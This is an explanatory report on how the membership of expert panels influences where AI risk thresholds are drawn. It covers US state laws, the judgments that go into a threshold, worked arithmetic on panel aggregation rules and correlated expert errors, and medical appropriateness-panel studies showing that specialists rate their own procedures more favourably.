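# How the composition of expert panels shapes where AI risk thresholds get drawn

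## What an AI risk threshold is and which judgments it contains

An artificial intelligence (AI) risk threshold is a point, stated in advance, at which a model becomes so dangerous that its developer must add safeguards or stop. Companies that build advanced AI, and the governments that oversee them, increasingly set such thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised to publish thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), held in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, commits each company to name the point at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company also agreed to take input from trusted actors, such as its home government, and to explain how it chose the threshold. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold,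 the company would not develop or deploy it.

The commitments do not specify who makes that judgment. Companies, legislatures and international bodies often turn to an expert panel, a group chosen for its knowledge and asked for a joint judgment, whether its members meet, vote or answer questionnaires. A panel's composition, meaning who sits on it, might affect where the threshold is set. How much it can do so depends on what sort of judgment goes into the threshold.

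### The statutory figure and the terms around it

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier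 AI Models*.

The figure resembles a risk threshold, which is a stated level of expected harm, or of likelihood and severity together, above which a body does not accept a risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples from older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. The two state laws, by contrast, give numbers only for severity. For likelihood they use the words "foreseeable and material", which careful readers could interpret very differently.

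A risk threshold reflects a risk tolerance, which is how much risk a person or organization is willing to accept in return for the benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that some standards treat the two terms as synonyms. Distinguishing them is useful because a company can have a tolerance that it has never written down.

A capability threshold is a stated level of model capability at which the developer must strengthen safeguards or halt. One example could be the ability to give expert-level help with a biological weapon. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) include the matching safeguards in their definition, but warn that others use the term for the capability alone.

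A dangerous-capability criterion is the test result or other evidence that counts as showing that a model has reached the level. Often the criterion concerns uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains by using the model instead of other available tools. A developer might give one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, after deciding how much better the first group's laboratory plans must be to meet the criterion. SB 53 similarly excludes risks from information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form, but it contains no test. Large developers must define and assess their own capability thresholds, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that September, confirms that the bill prescribes no particular standards for what they disclose.

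A red line is a capability, behaviour or use that is ruled out whatever its benefits. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Western and Chinese scientists, proposed several in 2024, including one that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold can usually continue once it has added the right protections, but added protections don't permit it to continue past a red line.

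A frontier safety framework combines these pieces. It is a developer's published policy that sets thresholds for its most advanced models and specifies what happens when a model crosses them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists the usual parts: capability thresholds, tests of whether a model is near them, protections against theft and misuse, and conditions for halting. Both state laws require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish such a framework.

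Koessler and colleagues describe how a risk threshold should connect to a capability threshold. A company or regulator would first set a risk threshold, such as the yearly probability it will accept of an incident that kills or injures more than 50 people. It would then build a risk model that lays out the steps from an AI model's abilities to the harm. For example, a terrorist group might conceive of a weapon, develop it with the AI model's help, and release it. The company or regulator would work back through those steps to look for the level of biological capability at which the estimated risk exceeds the accepted level. That capability level becomes the capability threshold, and the company still has to choose tests for whether a model has reached it. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, they recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without determining them.

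Companies have mostly done the opposite. In 2024 the same researchers found that companies had set capability thresholds but apparently no clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) still described company thresholds as ad hoc and thinly justified. It also noted that Google DeepMind defines its cyberattack threshold by added harm, while OpenAI defines its own by what the model can do, so a model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

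### What the model can do, what would follow, and what is acceptable

Whoever sets a threshold makes three judgments, often without separating them. The first is what the model can do. The second is how much harm would follow if people had access to a model that could do it. The third is how much of that harm, at what likelihood, a society or a company should accept.

A formula that Anterola and colleagues use for deliberate misuse makes the division easier to see. For each route to an attack,

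expected yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

The harm due to an AI model is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm without it. Suppose that 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would do $1 billion of damage, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of success. Expected harm without the model is then $200 million a year. An expert who thinks the model would raise the chance to 2 per cent would estimate the added harm at $200 million a year, while one who thinks it would raise the chance to 1.1 per cent would estimate $20 million. These experts disagree about capability and consequences, and better tests of the model or better information about attackers could bring their estimates closer. But even if they agreed on $200 million, they could still disagree about whether to release the model.

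Capability is the easiest of these to examine, since a developer can test the model. Consequences are much harder to estimate. Even for cybercrime without AI, the estimate of worldwide damage that Anterola and colleagues use is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Most of the other values in their cyber calculation are their own illustrative assumptions, and they judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any numerical floor. Part of the difficulty is that the relevant knowledge is divided between companies and governments. Koessler and colleagues observe that companies know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments hold the intelligence on malicious actors and on society's weak points. A panel drawn from only one of these groups would lack knowledge it needs.

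A threshold also depends on how harm is counted. The statutory figure applies to a single incident. Two thousand separate attacks in a year, at $1 million each, would cost $2 billion, but none would meet the definition.

Acceptability can't be measured. Koessler and colleagues identify three trade-offs in deciding what risk is acceptable: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when all of these are uncertain. Regulators in other fields make these trade-offs very differently. The likelihood they accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Some of this 100,000-fold difference is justified because the rules cover different activities with different benefits, but engineering differences seem unlikely to explain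 all of it.

The American figure has also changed. In July 2025, SB 53 referred to more than 100 people, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's earlier analysis, and by September the number was 50. New York's figure fell too. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), an earlier version of the RAISE Act, set it at 100 or more. A virologist can estimate how many people a given pathogen would kill, but virology can't determine whether the threshold should be 50 or 100.

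That earlier New York text also barred developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Neither the amended act nor SB 53 has such a ban. In both, the figure determines which risks a developer's framework must address, and the developer decides what probability of such harm to accept. The legislatures therefore decided how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic and left the rest of the acceptability judgment to the companies.

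Expertise therefore helps mainly in judging capability and consequences, while deciding what risk is acceptable is a value judgment. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate people to make it. The experts whom Schuett and colleagues surveyed only mildly supported basing risk thresholds on expert opinion. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), their average rating was 0.63, about the same as for borrowing thresholds from other industries (0.61) or using cost-benefit analysis (0.59).

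In practice, estimating a risk and judging whether it is acceptable are not fully separate. Experts know things that bear on acceptability, such as what a safeguard costs or what benefits a delay would postpone. Values also affect the estimates, because someone who fears a missed danger more than a false alarm may reasonably act on weaker evidence. Capability thresholds tend to hide the judgment about acceptability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that they can encode a risk tolerance implicitly. If a company asks a panel of biologists how capable a model may be before it needs stronger safeguards, the biologists must assume some acceptable level of harm to answer, and probably nobody will ask them which level they assumed.

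### Why membership and conclusions might go together

Researchers have studied five features of panel composition: profession, employer, financial ties (fees, grants, shares), nationality, and prior position, meaning what a member had argued before joining. Profession is the most familiar. A surgeon and a physician may judge the same operation differently, and so may a software engineer and a virologist assessing the same model. Employer is distinct from profession because two engineers can have the same training while one works for a developer and the other for its regulator.

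Finding that one of these features goes with a certain conclusion does not explain why it does. The survey by Schuett and colleagues asked whether the limits of existing tests make it hard to set and assess capability thresholds. Respondents from the private sector averaged 0.67, and everyone else averaged 1.46. The true difference may well be smaller, because the private-sector group had only about 25 people and the researchers picked out the widest gaps among 98 statements. Even if the difference is real, these averages don't explain why the two groups answered differently.

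It might reflect bias. People who work for developers have a stake in the tests being good enough, since admitting that they aren't invites outside scrutiny. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a financial, professional or personal stake that could sway a member's judgment. Respondents worried a good deal about such conflicts. The statement that conflicts of interest can influence threshold-setting averaged 1.54, the second-highest score in the survey.

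Or it might reflect knowledge, since some of the same people have presumably built and run these tests and may know better than an outsider what the tests can detect. If so, excluding them would make the panel look less biased but leave it less informed.

Differences in values may better explain another gap in the survey. Private-sector respondents agreed less than others (0.50 against 1.33) that a company whose model exceeds a capability threshold should notify an independent public body. Two people who agree about the danger could disagree about notification because one cares more about oversight and the other about the burden on companies.

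The remaining possibility is selection, where membership and conclusions are correlated even though neither the job nor the seat on the panel has changed anyone's mind. An engineer who already thinks the dangers are modest is more likely to take a job with a developer, and an organiser may invite people whose views they already know and like. The survey's own sample also depended on who was invited and who accepted. Most of the invitations went to a network of experts that advises the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and 166 of the 379 people invited took part.

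These explanations can all be true, and they imply conflicting remedies. Barring company employees from a panel, for example, would remove their knowledge along with their bias. Asking members to estimate the harm separately from stating the level they would accept can help tell the explanations apart. If their estimates agree but the levels they would accept differ, values are the more likely cause. If the gap closes once everyone has seen the same evidence, the cause was probably a difference in knowledge. Selection is harder to detect without a record of members' views before their appointment, and bias is hardest to detect because people with a stake in an answer may sincerely believe it.

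### The kinds of evidence

The easiest way to study how a panel's composition affects its threshold is by calculation, which requires only the spread of members' views and a rule for combining them, such as an average or a majority vote. The calculation gives the exact change in the threshold when some members leave and others join, but only for hypothetical panels whose members never persuade one another.

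A more direct test is to give the same cases to panels with different members. Medical researchers have done this with appropriateness ratings, which score from 1 to 9 whether a procedure's benefits outweigh its harms in a described case. If the panels had the same evidence and followed the same procedure, any difference in their ratings comes from who sat on them or from chance. Running several panels of similar make-up gives an idea of how much ratings differ by chance alone. The comparison cannot show which panel was right.

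Researchers have also watched panels at work. Observation can show how a panel reaches its conclusion, who speaks and whose wording is kept, which comparing final scores can't. But these studies usually cover few panels, and they lack a second panel to show what other people would have concluded.

Surveys reach many people and show how opinion differs between groups before anyone deliberates, but those differences may shrink or grow in a meeting. Membership lists, declarations of interest, drafts and published thresholds establish who sat on a panel and what it produced. With documents from enough panels, researchers can look for a correlation between membership and thresholds, although bias, knowledge, values and selection could each produce one.

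## How changing a panel's members moves its conclusion: the arithmetic

The calculation starts with the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, the source of the 1-to-9 ratings, because it has an unusually explicit rule for combining members' judgments. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the method in the mid-1980s to find out how often doctors performed procedures that patients didn't need, and how often patients went without procedures they did need. Clinical trials rarely covered the full range of patients doctors see, so the researchers combined the trial evidence with expert judgment.

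### The RAND/UCLA procedure

*The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) sets out the steps. The organisers first review the literature on a procedure and write a list of cases. One case might be a patient with two diseased coronary arteries, a low to moderate surgical risk, and severe chest pain despite the best drug treatment. Lists have run from about 200 cases to more than 3,000.

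The organisers then choose the panel, often from medical societies' nominees. The earliest panels had nine members, enough for some diversity but few enough for everyone to speak, and the manual allows seven to 15. Most panels mix doctors who perform the procedure with doctors in related fields. Coulter, Elfenbaum and colleagues (2016), in *SEaRCH™ expert panel process*, describe a panel of five academics and four practising clinicians.

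Each member reads the literature review and rates every case at home, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. The scale runs from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). A 5 can mean that the harms and benefits are about equal or that the member can't tell. Members must ignore cost and imagine an average patient with an average doctor in an average hospital.

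The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a sheet showing their own rating and the distribution of everyone's ratings. A moderator focuses on the cases where ratings differ most, to learn whether members really disagree or have understood the case differently. Members then rate every case again individually, and nobody presses them to agree.

The organisers classify each case by the median (middle value) of these second ratings. A median of 7 to 9 makes the procedure "appropriate" for that case, 4 to 6 "uncertain", and 1 to 3 "inappropriate". If members disagree, the case is uncertain whatever the median. On a nine-member panel, disagreement usually means that at least three members rate the case 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

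The definition of disagreement can also change the result. In an example from the manual, eight of twelve members rate a case 1 to 3 and four rate it 7 or 8. The usual rule counts this as disagreement, so the case is uncertain. A newer measure, based on the spread of the middle ratings and their distance from 5, finds no disagreement, so the case is inappropriate. *Assessment of the appropriateness of the i-CONSENT guidelines recommendations* (Fons-Martinez, Ferrer-Albero and Diez-Domingo, 2021) reports a larger effect. Its 14 panel members rated 53 recommendations about informed consent in clinical studies. The study required positive agreement, which left 11 recommendations uncertain. The original method requires only the absence of disagreement, and under that rule the same ratings would have made all 53 appropriate.

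### Replacing two surgeons

Suppose nine doctors rate an operation that clears a neck artery to prevent strokes. The numbers are illustrative. Four surgeons rate it 8, 8, 7 and 7, two neurologists rate it 5 and 4, and three other doctors rate it 7, 6 and 6. In order, the ratings are 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8. The median is 7, so the operation counts as appropriate.

If two more neurologists, who give 5 and 4, replace two of the surgeons, who gave 8 and 7, the ratings become 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8. The median is now 6, so the panel rates the operation as uncertain, although the evidence and the other seven doctors' ratings have not changed.

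One replacement would have been enough. The median of nine ratings is 7 or higher only when at least five members give a 7 or higher, so the classification amounts to a majority vote on whether the case deserves at least a 7. The original panel had exactly five such members. Replacing one of them with a neurologist lowers the median to 6, whether the neurologist gives a 6 or a 1. If all nine members had given at least a 7, changing the result would have taken five such replacements.

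Composition therefore matters most in borderline cases, and a long list of cases is likely to include some. In 1996, a Spanish heart panel met again to consider 90 apparent inconsistencies among about 2,000 cases. Fitch and colleagues report that most were borderline and that a small shift by one or two members would have changed the classification.

Chance also affects a panel's conclusion. Suppose, again for illustration, that members rate independently, and that a surgeon has an 80 per cent chance of giving a 7 or higher and a neurologist has a 30 per cent chance. A panel of six surgeons and three neurologists would then call the operation appropriate 83 per cent of the time, and a panel of three surgeons and six neurologists would do so 40 per cent of the time. Profession has a large effect here, but two panels that each had six surgeons and three neurologists would still reach different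 classifications 28 per cent of the time. If a researcher compares only two panels and they differ, the difference is therefore weak evidence that profession was the cause.

### From ratings to expected deaths

A panel on AI risk might estimate a probability instead of giving a rating. The expected-harm formula that Anterola and colleagues use for deliberate misuse shows what such an estimate does to a threshold. In this illustrative case, a government will accept up to 100 additional expected deaths a year from the release of a model. Attackers make 20 attempts a year with or without the model, and each success kills 1,000 people. Then

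additional expected deaths = 20 × added probability of success × 1,000.

The model reaches the threshold of 100 added expected deaths a year when the added probability is 100 ÷ 20,000, or 0.005. A panel with a median estimate of 0.002 would put the model at 40 deaths a year, below the threshold, while a panel with a median of 0.01 would put it at 200, above the threshold.

The numbers here are invented because developers publish little that could replace them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework 0 per cent on whether it states its risk tolerance as a numerical probability and severity. Raman and colleagues recommend making thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would agree on whether a model has crossed them. That would help, but the two panels reach opposite answers even with a limit of 100 expected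 deaths, which is as specific as a threshold can be.

Estimates of an attack's chance of success can easily differ this much. Anterola and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the stages together, because an attacker must complete every stage in turn. An expert who gives each of five stages a 50 per cent chance puts the whole attack at 3 per cent. An expert who gives each stage 60 per cent arrives at 8 per cent, more than twice as high.

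The result can also depend on which quantity the panel combines. Suppose three members give these estimates, with 1,000 deaths per success as before:

| Member | Attempts per year | Added probability | Additional expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.001 | 50 |
| B | 20 | 0.006 | 120 |
| C | 5 | 0.01 | 50 |

Two of the three panel members put the total below the limit of 100, and the median total is 50. But an organiser who calculates the total from the median number of attempts (20) and the median probability (0.006) gets 120, which is over the limit.

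### Median, mean and unanimity

Suppose again that there are 20 attempts a year, and that a panel's nine members estimate the added probability as 0.0005, 0.001, 0.001, 0.002, 0.002, 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1. The table shows the result under three rules for this panel and after each of two changes in membership. All the figures are illustrative.

| Rule | Original panel | Member at 0.1 replaced by one at 0.004 | Members at 0.001 and 0.002 replaced by two at 0.01 and 0.02 |
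|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 40 deaths, not crossed | 40 deaths, not crossed | 200 deaths, crossed |
| Mean | 312 deaths, crossed | 99 deaths, not crossed | 372 deaths, crossed |
| Unanimity that the threshold is crossed | No, 3 of 9 agree | No, 2 of 9 agree | No, 5 of 9 agree |

The mean is very sensitive to the highest estimate. A single estimate above 0.045 would put the mean over the critical 0.005 even if the other eight members answered zero. A low estimate has much less effect, because a probability can't fall below zero. With the median, an extreme estimate counts no more than a moderate one on the same side, but a few replacements near the middle can change the result.

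Whether the mean or the median is better depends on why the extreme member's estimate is extreme. If each member is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability to use, since a one-in-nine chance that the danger is large is a serious danger. If the extreme estimate is a mistake or an exaggeration, the median protects better against it. Nobody can tell which is true from the members' estimates alone.

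Requiring unanimity gives every panel member a veto. The US National Institutes of Health secluded panel members at its consensus conferences until they agreed on a statement. Coulter and colleagues write that the result was often the "lowest common denominator", and that such panels may be more prone to bias from dominant members. Statements may become weaker because a strong one can fail even when each member is likely to accept it. If each of nine members independently has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a strong statement, all nine will accept it only 39 per cent of the time. With 60 members, the chance is about 0.2 per cent.

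A unanimity rule also needs a default for when members fail to agree. If the company restricts the model only when everyone agrees that the threshold is crossed, the least worried member decides. If the company releases the model only when everyone agrees that the threshold is not crossed, the most worried member decides. Six of the nine members of the original panel think that the threshold is not crossed, so the panel isn't unanimous either way, and the default determines whether the company releases the model.

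### The same estimate, different lines

So far the government has fixed the acceptable level of harm in advance. Koessler and colleagues favour this because it stops companies from deciding afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable, though they warn that it also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. But organisers often ask a panel only whether a developer should restrict a model, so each member must decide how much risk is acceptable as well as estimate the risk.

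A simple rule shows where that line falls. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, meaning that it would cause a large loss, L, if the developer did not restrict it. (This is different from the probability that a single attack succeeds.) Let C be the cost of restricting a model that turns out to be safe, such as lost medical research or lost revenue. If the developer restricts the model, the expected loss is (1 − p)C, because the restriction is needless only when the model is safe. If the developer doesn't restrict it, the expected loss is pL. Restriction is the better choice when

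(1 − p)C < pL,

which rearranges to

p > C/(C + L).

A member who considers the loss 49 times as bad as a needless restriction should restrict the model whenever p is above 1/50, or 2 per cent. A member who considers it nine times as bad should wait until p is above 10 per cent. If both believe that p is 5 per cent, the first will vote to restrict and the second will vote against. On a panel of nine where everyone accepts the 5 per cent estimate, five members with the 2 per cent threshold would outvote four with the 10 per cent threshold, and replacing one of the five with someone who shares the higher threshold would reverse the decision. More research on the model would lead the two groups to vote the same way only if it moved their shared estimate below 2 per cent or above 10 per cent.

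The rule holds only if a restriction would prevent the whole loss. A member who thinks it would prevent only half should replace L with L/2, which raises the threshold from 2 per cent to about 4 per cent. Two members with identical values can therefore vote differently because they disagree about how much of the loss the restriction would prevent.

Using two thresholds instead of one can reduce the effect of changing a panel's members. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Industries that use two thresholds typically require operators to reduce any risk in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Under such a system, a small shift in the panel's estimate would usually change how much a developer must do rather than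 whether it may release the model. The RAND/UCLA method similarly has an "uncertain" category between "appropriate" and "inappropriate".

### Larger panels and shared errors

Appointing more members can reduce the influence of each one on a panel's conclusion. This works well if their errors are independent, because independent errors tend to cancel. But experts who trained in the same field, read the same papers or work for the same company are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

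Suppose that each of n members makes an error with variance s² (a measure of how widely the errors scatter), and that the errors of any two members have correlation r. The variance of the panel's mean is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rs², divided by n²:

variance of the mean = [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²]/n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

As n grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. With the illustrative values s = 1 and r = 0.3, a single expert has a variance of 1 and a panel of nine has a variance of about 0.38. Increasing the panel from nine to 60 lowers the variance only to 0.31, and no number of members can bring it below 0.3. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) describes the correlation between experts as a constant penalty that adding more experts does not reduce.

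*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be "remarkably low". Under the same assumptions as above, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) gives the equivalent number for n members with correlation r as n/[1 + (n − 1)r]. With a correlation of 0.3, nine members are equivalent to about 2.6 independent experts, and 60 members to about 3.2.

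Economic forecasts fit this pattern closely. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) averaged the forecasts of randomly chosen groups of different sizes from a quarterly survey of US professional forecasters, using data from 1968 to 2023. They then compared the averages with what happened. As the groups grew, the mean squared error levelled off at about 80 per cent of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60 per cent for inflation. Groups of five to ten achieved most of the improvement. In the formula above, those levels correspond to correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, much higher than the 0.3 in the example.

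Drawing members from different backgrounds can reduce the variance of a panel's mean estimate more than adding members does. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.6 between people with the same background and 0.1 between people with different backgrounds. The mean estimate of nine members with the same background then has a variance of 0.64. Expanding the panel to 60 such members lowers the variance only to 0.61, while drawing the nine equally from three backgrounds lowers it to 0.31. These numbers are again illustrative, but *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) reaches a similar, more general conclusion that the best judge to add is the one who differs most from the others, sometimes even if that person is less skilled. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* qualifies this for small panels. It finds that the most accurate type of forecaster should form the majority of a small group, while the type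 whose members share the fewest errors should dominate a large one.

Panel members who exchange views may also pass on their mistakes. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) shows that averaging experts' forecasts after they have communicated can be less accurate than averaging their original forecasts, depending on who communicates with whom. The RAND/UCLA method keeps the ratings from before and after discussion, so its organisers can at least see how far the ratings moved.

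The variance formula also leaves out the panel's average error. If every member underestimates a danger by half, the mean will too, however many members there are. If only one group does so, the panel's mean depends directly on that group's share of the seats. In the surgical example, the two departing surgeons' ratings averaged 7.5 and the arriving neurologists' averaged 4.5. Replacing two of the nine members therefore lowered the panel's mean by two-ninths of 3, or 0.67, from 6.44 to 5.78.

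Diebold and colleagues could measure shared errors because they had decades of forecasts and outcomes. No comparable record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. An organiser who appoints a virologist, a software engineer and an intelligence analyst can reasonably expect their errors to overlap less than those of three software engineers, but can't yet calculate by how much.

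## Medical panels that rated the same cases

The closest thing to a controlled test of panel composition comes from medicine. Since the 1980s, researchers have given the same list of cases to a panel of surgeons and a panel of mixed specialties, or compared the surgeons on a mixed panel with its other members. Most of these studies used the 1-to-9 appropriateness ratings. The studies fairly consistently find that doctors who perform a procedure rate it more favourably than doctors who don't. It is much less clear how large the difference is and whether it comes from bias or knowledge.

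### Single-specialty panels against mixed ones

In 1991, Scott and Black compared how two British panels, one all surgeons and the other a mix of relevant specialists, rated cholecystectomy, the removal of the gallbladder. *Consensus development methods, and their use in clinical guideline development* (Murphy, Black and colleagues, 1998), a review for Britain's National Health Service, reports that the surgeons rated the operation appropriate in 29 per cent of cases and inappropriate in 27 per cent, while the mixed panel rated it appropriate in 13 per cent and inappropriate in 50 per cent. *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics* (Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues, 2007) notes that the panels' views diverged between the first and second ratings, despite discussion.

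Leape and colleagues made the same comparison in 1992 for carotid endarterectomy, the neck-artery operation from the earlier illustration. According to Murphy and colleagues, the all-surgical panel rated it appropriate in 24 per cent of cases and the mixed panel in 14 per cent. The gap was wider for operations that surgeons had actually performed, with 70 per cent appropriate by the surgical panel's ratings and 38 per cent by the mixed panel's. A list of cases gives rare and common kinds of patient equal weight, and the panels evidently disagreed most about the common ones.

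The widest relative gap was over spinal manipulation for low back pain. *Impact of Varying Panel Membership on Ratings of Appropriateness in Consensus Panels* (Coulter and colleagues, 1995) compared two nine-member panels that RAND ran in 1990 and 1991, one mixed and one made up only of chiropractors. The chiropractors' list had 1,570 cases, according to *The Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation for Low-Back Pain* (Shekelle, Adams and colleagues, 1992). Both panels rated manipulation inappropriate more often than appropriate, but Murphy and colleagues report that the chiropractors rated it appropriate in 33 per cent of cases and the mixed panel in 9 per cent.

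The trade newspaper Dynamic Chiropractic listed three chiropractors, an osteopath and a family doctor trained in manipulation among the mixed panel's nine members, so the panel was hardly hostile to manipulation. A panel without those members might well have given even lower ratings. Paul Shekelle, who led the research, said in Dynamic Chiropractic's *Chiro. Panel Rates Appropriateness of Spinal Manipulation* that both panels considered manipulation appropriate for low back pain without sciatica (pain that runs down the leg) but differed over sciatica and chronic pain.

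The results for cataract surgery are more complicated. *Reproducibility of measures of overuse of cataract surgery by three physician panels* (1999) compared a panel of eye surgeons with two mixed panels, one that met and one that worked by mail. On a list of 2,894 cases, the eye surgeons rated surgery inappropriate in 0.4 per cent, and the mixed panels in 6.6 and 7.3 per cent. The researchers then applied the ratings to the records of 1,020 operations. By the ratings of both the eye surgeons and the mixed panel that met, 92 per cent of the operations were appropriate. Few of the real patients had the conditions these two panels disagreed about, so the difference in membership hardly affected the total. By the ratings of the mixed panel that worked by mail, only 70 per cent were appropriate, 22 percentage points lower than for the other mixed panel.

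None of these studies ran several panels of each kind, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the gap in any single study. In all four, the panel drawn from one specialty was the more favourable to that specialty's procedure. If specialty made no difference, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. This is suggestive, but researchers may have been less inclined to publish comparisons that found no difference.

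### Members of the same panel

When two panels differ, the cause may be a moderator or one persuasive member. Comparing subgroups within a panel largely avoids this problem, because everyone has read the same evidence and heard the same discussion. Kahan and colleagues compared subgroups in 1996, using 45 doctors on five panels that together rated six procedures. They sorted the doctors into performers (who carry out the procedure), doctors in related fields (who treat the same diseases), and primary care doctors. The table shows the percentage of cases that each group rated appropriate, as Murphy and colleagues report it.

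| Procedure | Performers | Related fields | Primary care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Coronary angiography (X-ray imaging of the heart's arteries) | 58 | 45 | 23 |
| Carotid endarterectomy | 34 | 16 | 14 |
| Cataract surgery | 53 | 54 | 40 |
| Coronary bypass surgery | 47 | 39 | 31 |
| Coronary angioplasty (opening a heart artery with a balloon) | 36 | 42 | 27 |

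Doctors who perform a procedure generally rated it about one point higher on the nine-point scale than primary care doctors did, and doctors in related fields fell in between. Even this modest difference can move many borderline cases over the cutoff of 7. Doctors who perform coronary angiography rated it appropriate in more than twice as many cases as primary care doctors did.

Angioplasty is an exception because the surgeons on the panel rated it appropriate more often than the cardiologists did, even though cardiologists perform it and surgeons perform the alternative, bypass surgery. *Effect of Specialty and Nationality on Panel Judgments* (Bernstein, Lazaro and colleagues, 2001) found the usual pattern for the same two procedures, with each specialty favoring the one it performs. Its panel of 13 surgeons and cardiologists from five European countries rated 842 cases. Depending on the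 patient's condition, the surgeons rated angioplasty 0.64 to 1.22 points lower than the cardiologists did, and bypass surgery 0.59 to 0.69 points higher. The exception may therefore reflect how few people sat on the earlier panel.

Doctors who don't operate also differ among themselves. Murphy and colleagues describe a 1993 study in which Fraser and colleagues found that gastroenterologists on a mixed panel were less likely than surgeons to favour removing the gallbladder, as expected, but also less likely than general physicians. Park and colleagues had earlier studied several procedures and found that the medical specialists' ratings were always close to the panel's average.

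Some panel members also shift more than others during discussion. Kahan and colleagues scored how far each doctor moved towards the panel's first-round median, and primary care doctors moved the most. For angioplasty, their average score was 0.76, compared with 0.33 for doctors who perform the procedure and 0.25 for those in related fields. Replacing a surgeon with a primary care doctor may therefore change the final ratings less than their initial views would suggest.

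The gap between specialists and other doctors can be small. In *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness*, Herrin, Etchason and colleagues (1997) compared the ratings of three vascular surgeons with those of the other six doctors on a panel about aortic aneurysm surgery, which repairs a dangerous swelling in the body's main artery. Over 782 cases, the surgeons' ratings of whether surgery was appropriate averaged 5.1 and the other doctors' averaged 4.5. For the 221 cases in which the panel also rated how necessary surgery was, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8. Kahan and colleagues' aneurysm figures probably came from the same panel, so the two studies should not count as independent evidence.

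The earlier example of replacing two surgeons assumed a gap of three points between the specialties. With a gap of 0.6, replacing two of the nine members would move the panel's mean by only 0.13. Still, the surgeons' ratings were closer to the guidelines of the vascular surgeons' own societies than the other doctors' ratings were, and Herrin and colleagues conclude that this split between the specialties explains why the whole panel's ratings departed so markedly from those guidelines.

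However, three surgeons is a very small sample. If two of them had averaged 4.5, like everyone else, and the third had averaged 6.3, the surgeons' mean would still have been 5.1. This weakness is easy to miss when each doctor rates many cases. Carpenter and colleagues point out that much of the research treated each rating as an independent observation, although one doctor's hundreds of ratings reflect the same habits and beliefs. This makes the reported differences look more certain than they are.

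Recent panels still divide by specialty. Thomson, Huygen and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriate referral and selection of patients with chronic pain*, asked 18 experts from nine European countries about spinal cord stimulation, which treats chronic pain with electrical pulses from an implant. The anaesthetists, the neurosurgeons and the remaining members (from psychology, physiotherapy and nursing) rated 386 cases, and the three groups' medians fell in the same category in only 47 per cent of them. Three groups that assigned categories at random, in the same proportions as the whole panel, would have matched in about 24 per cent.

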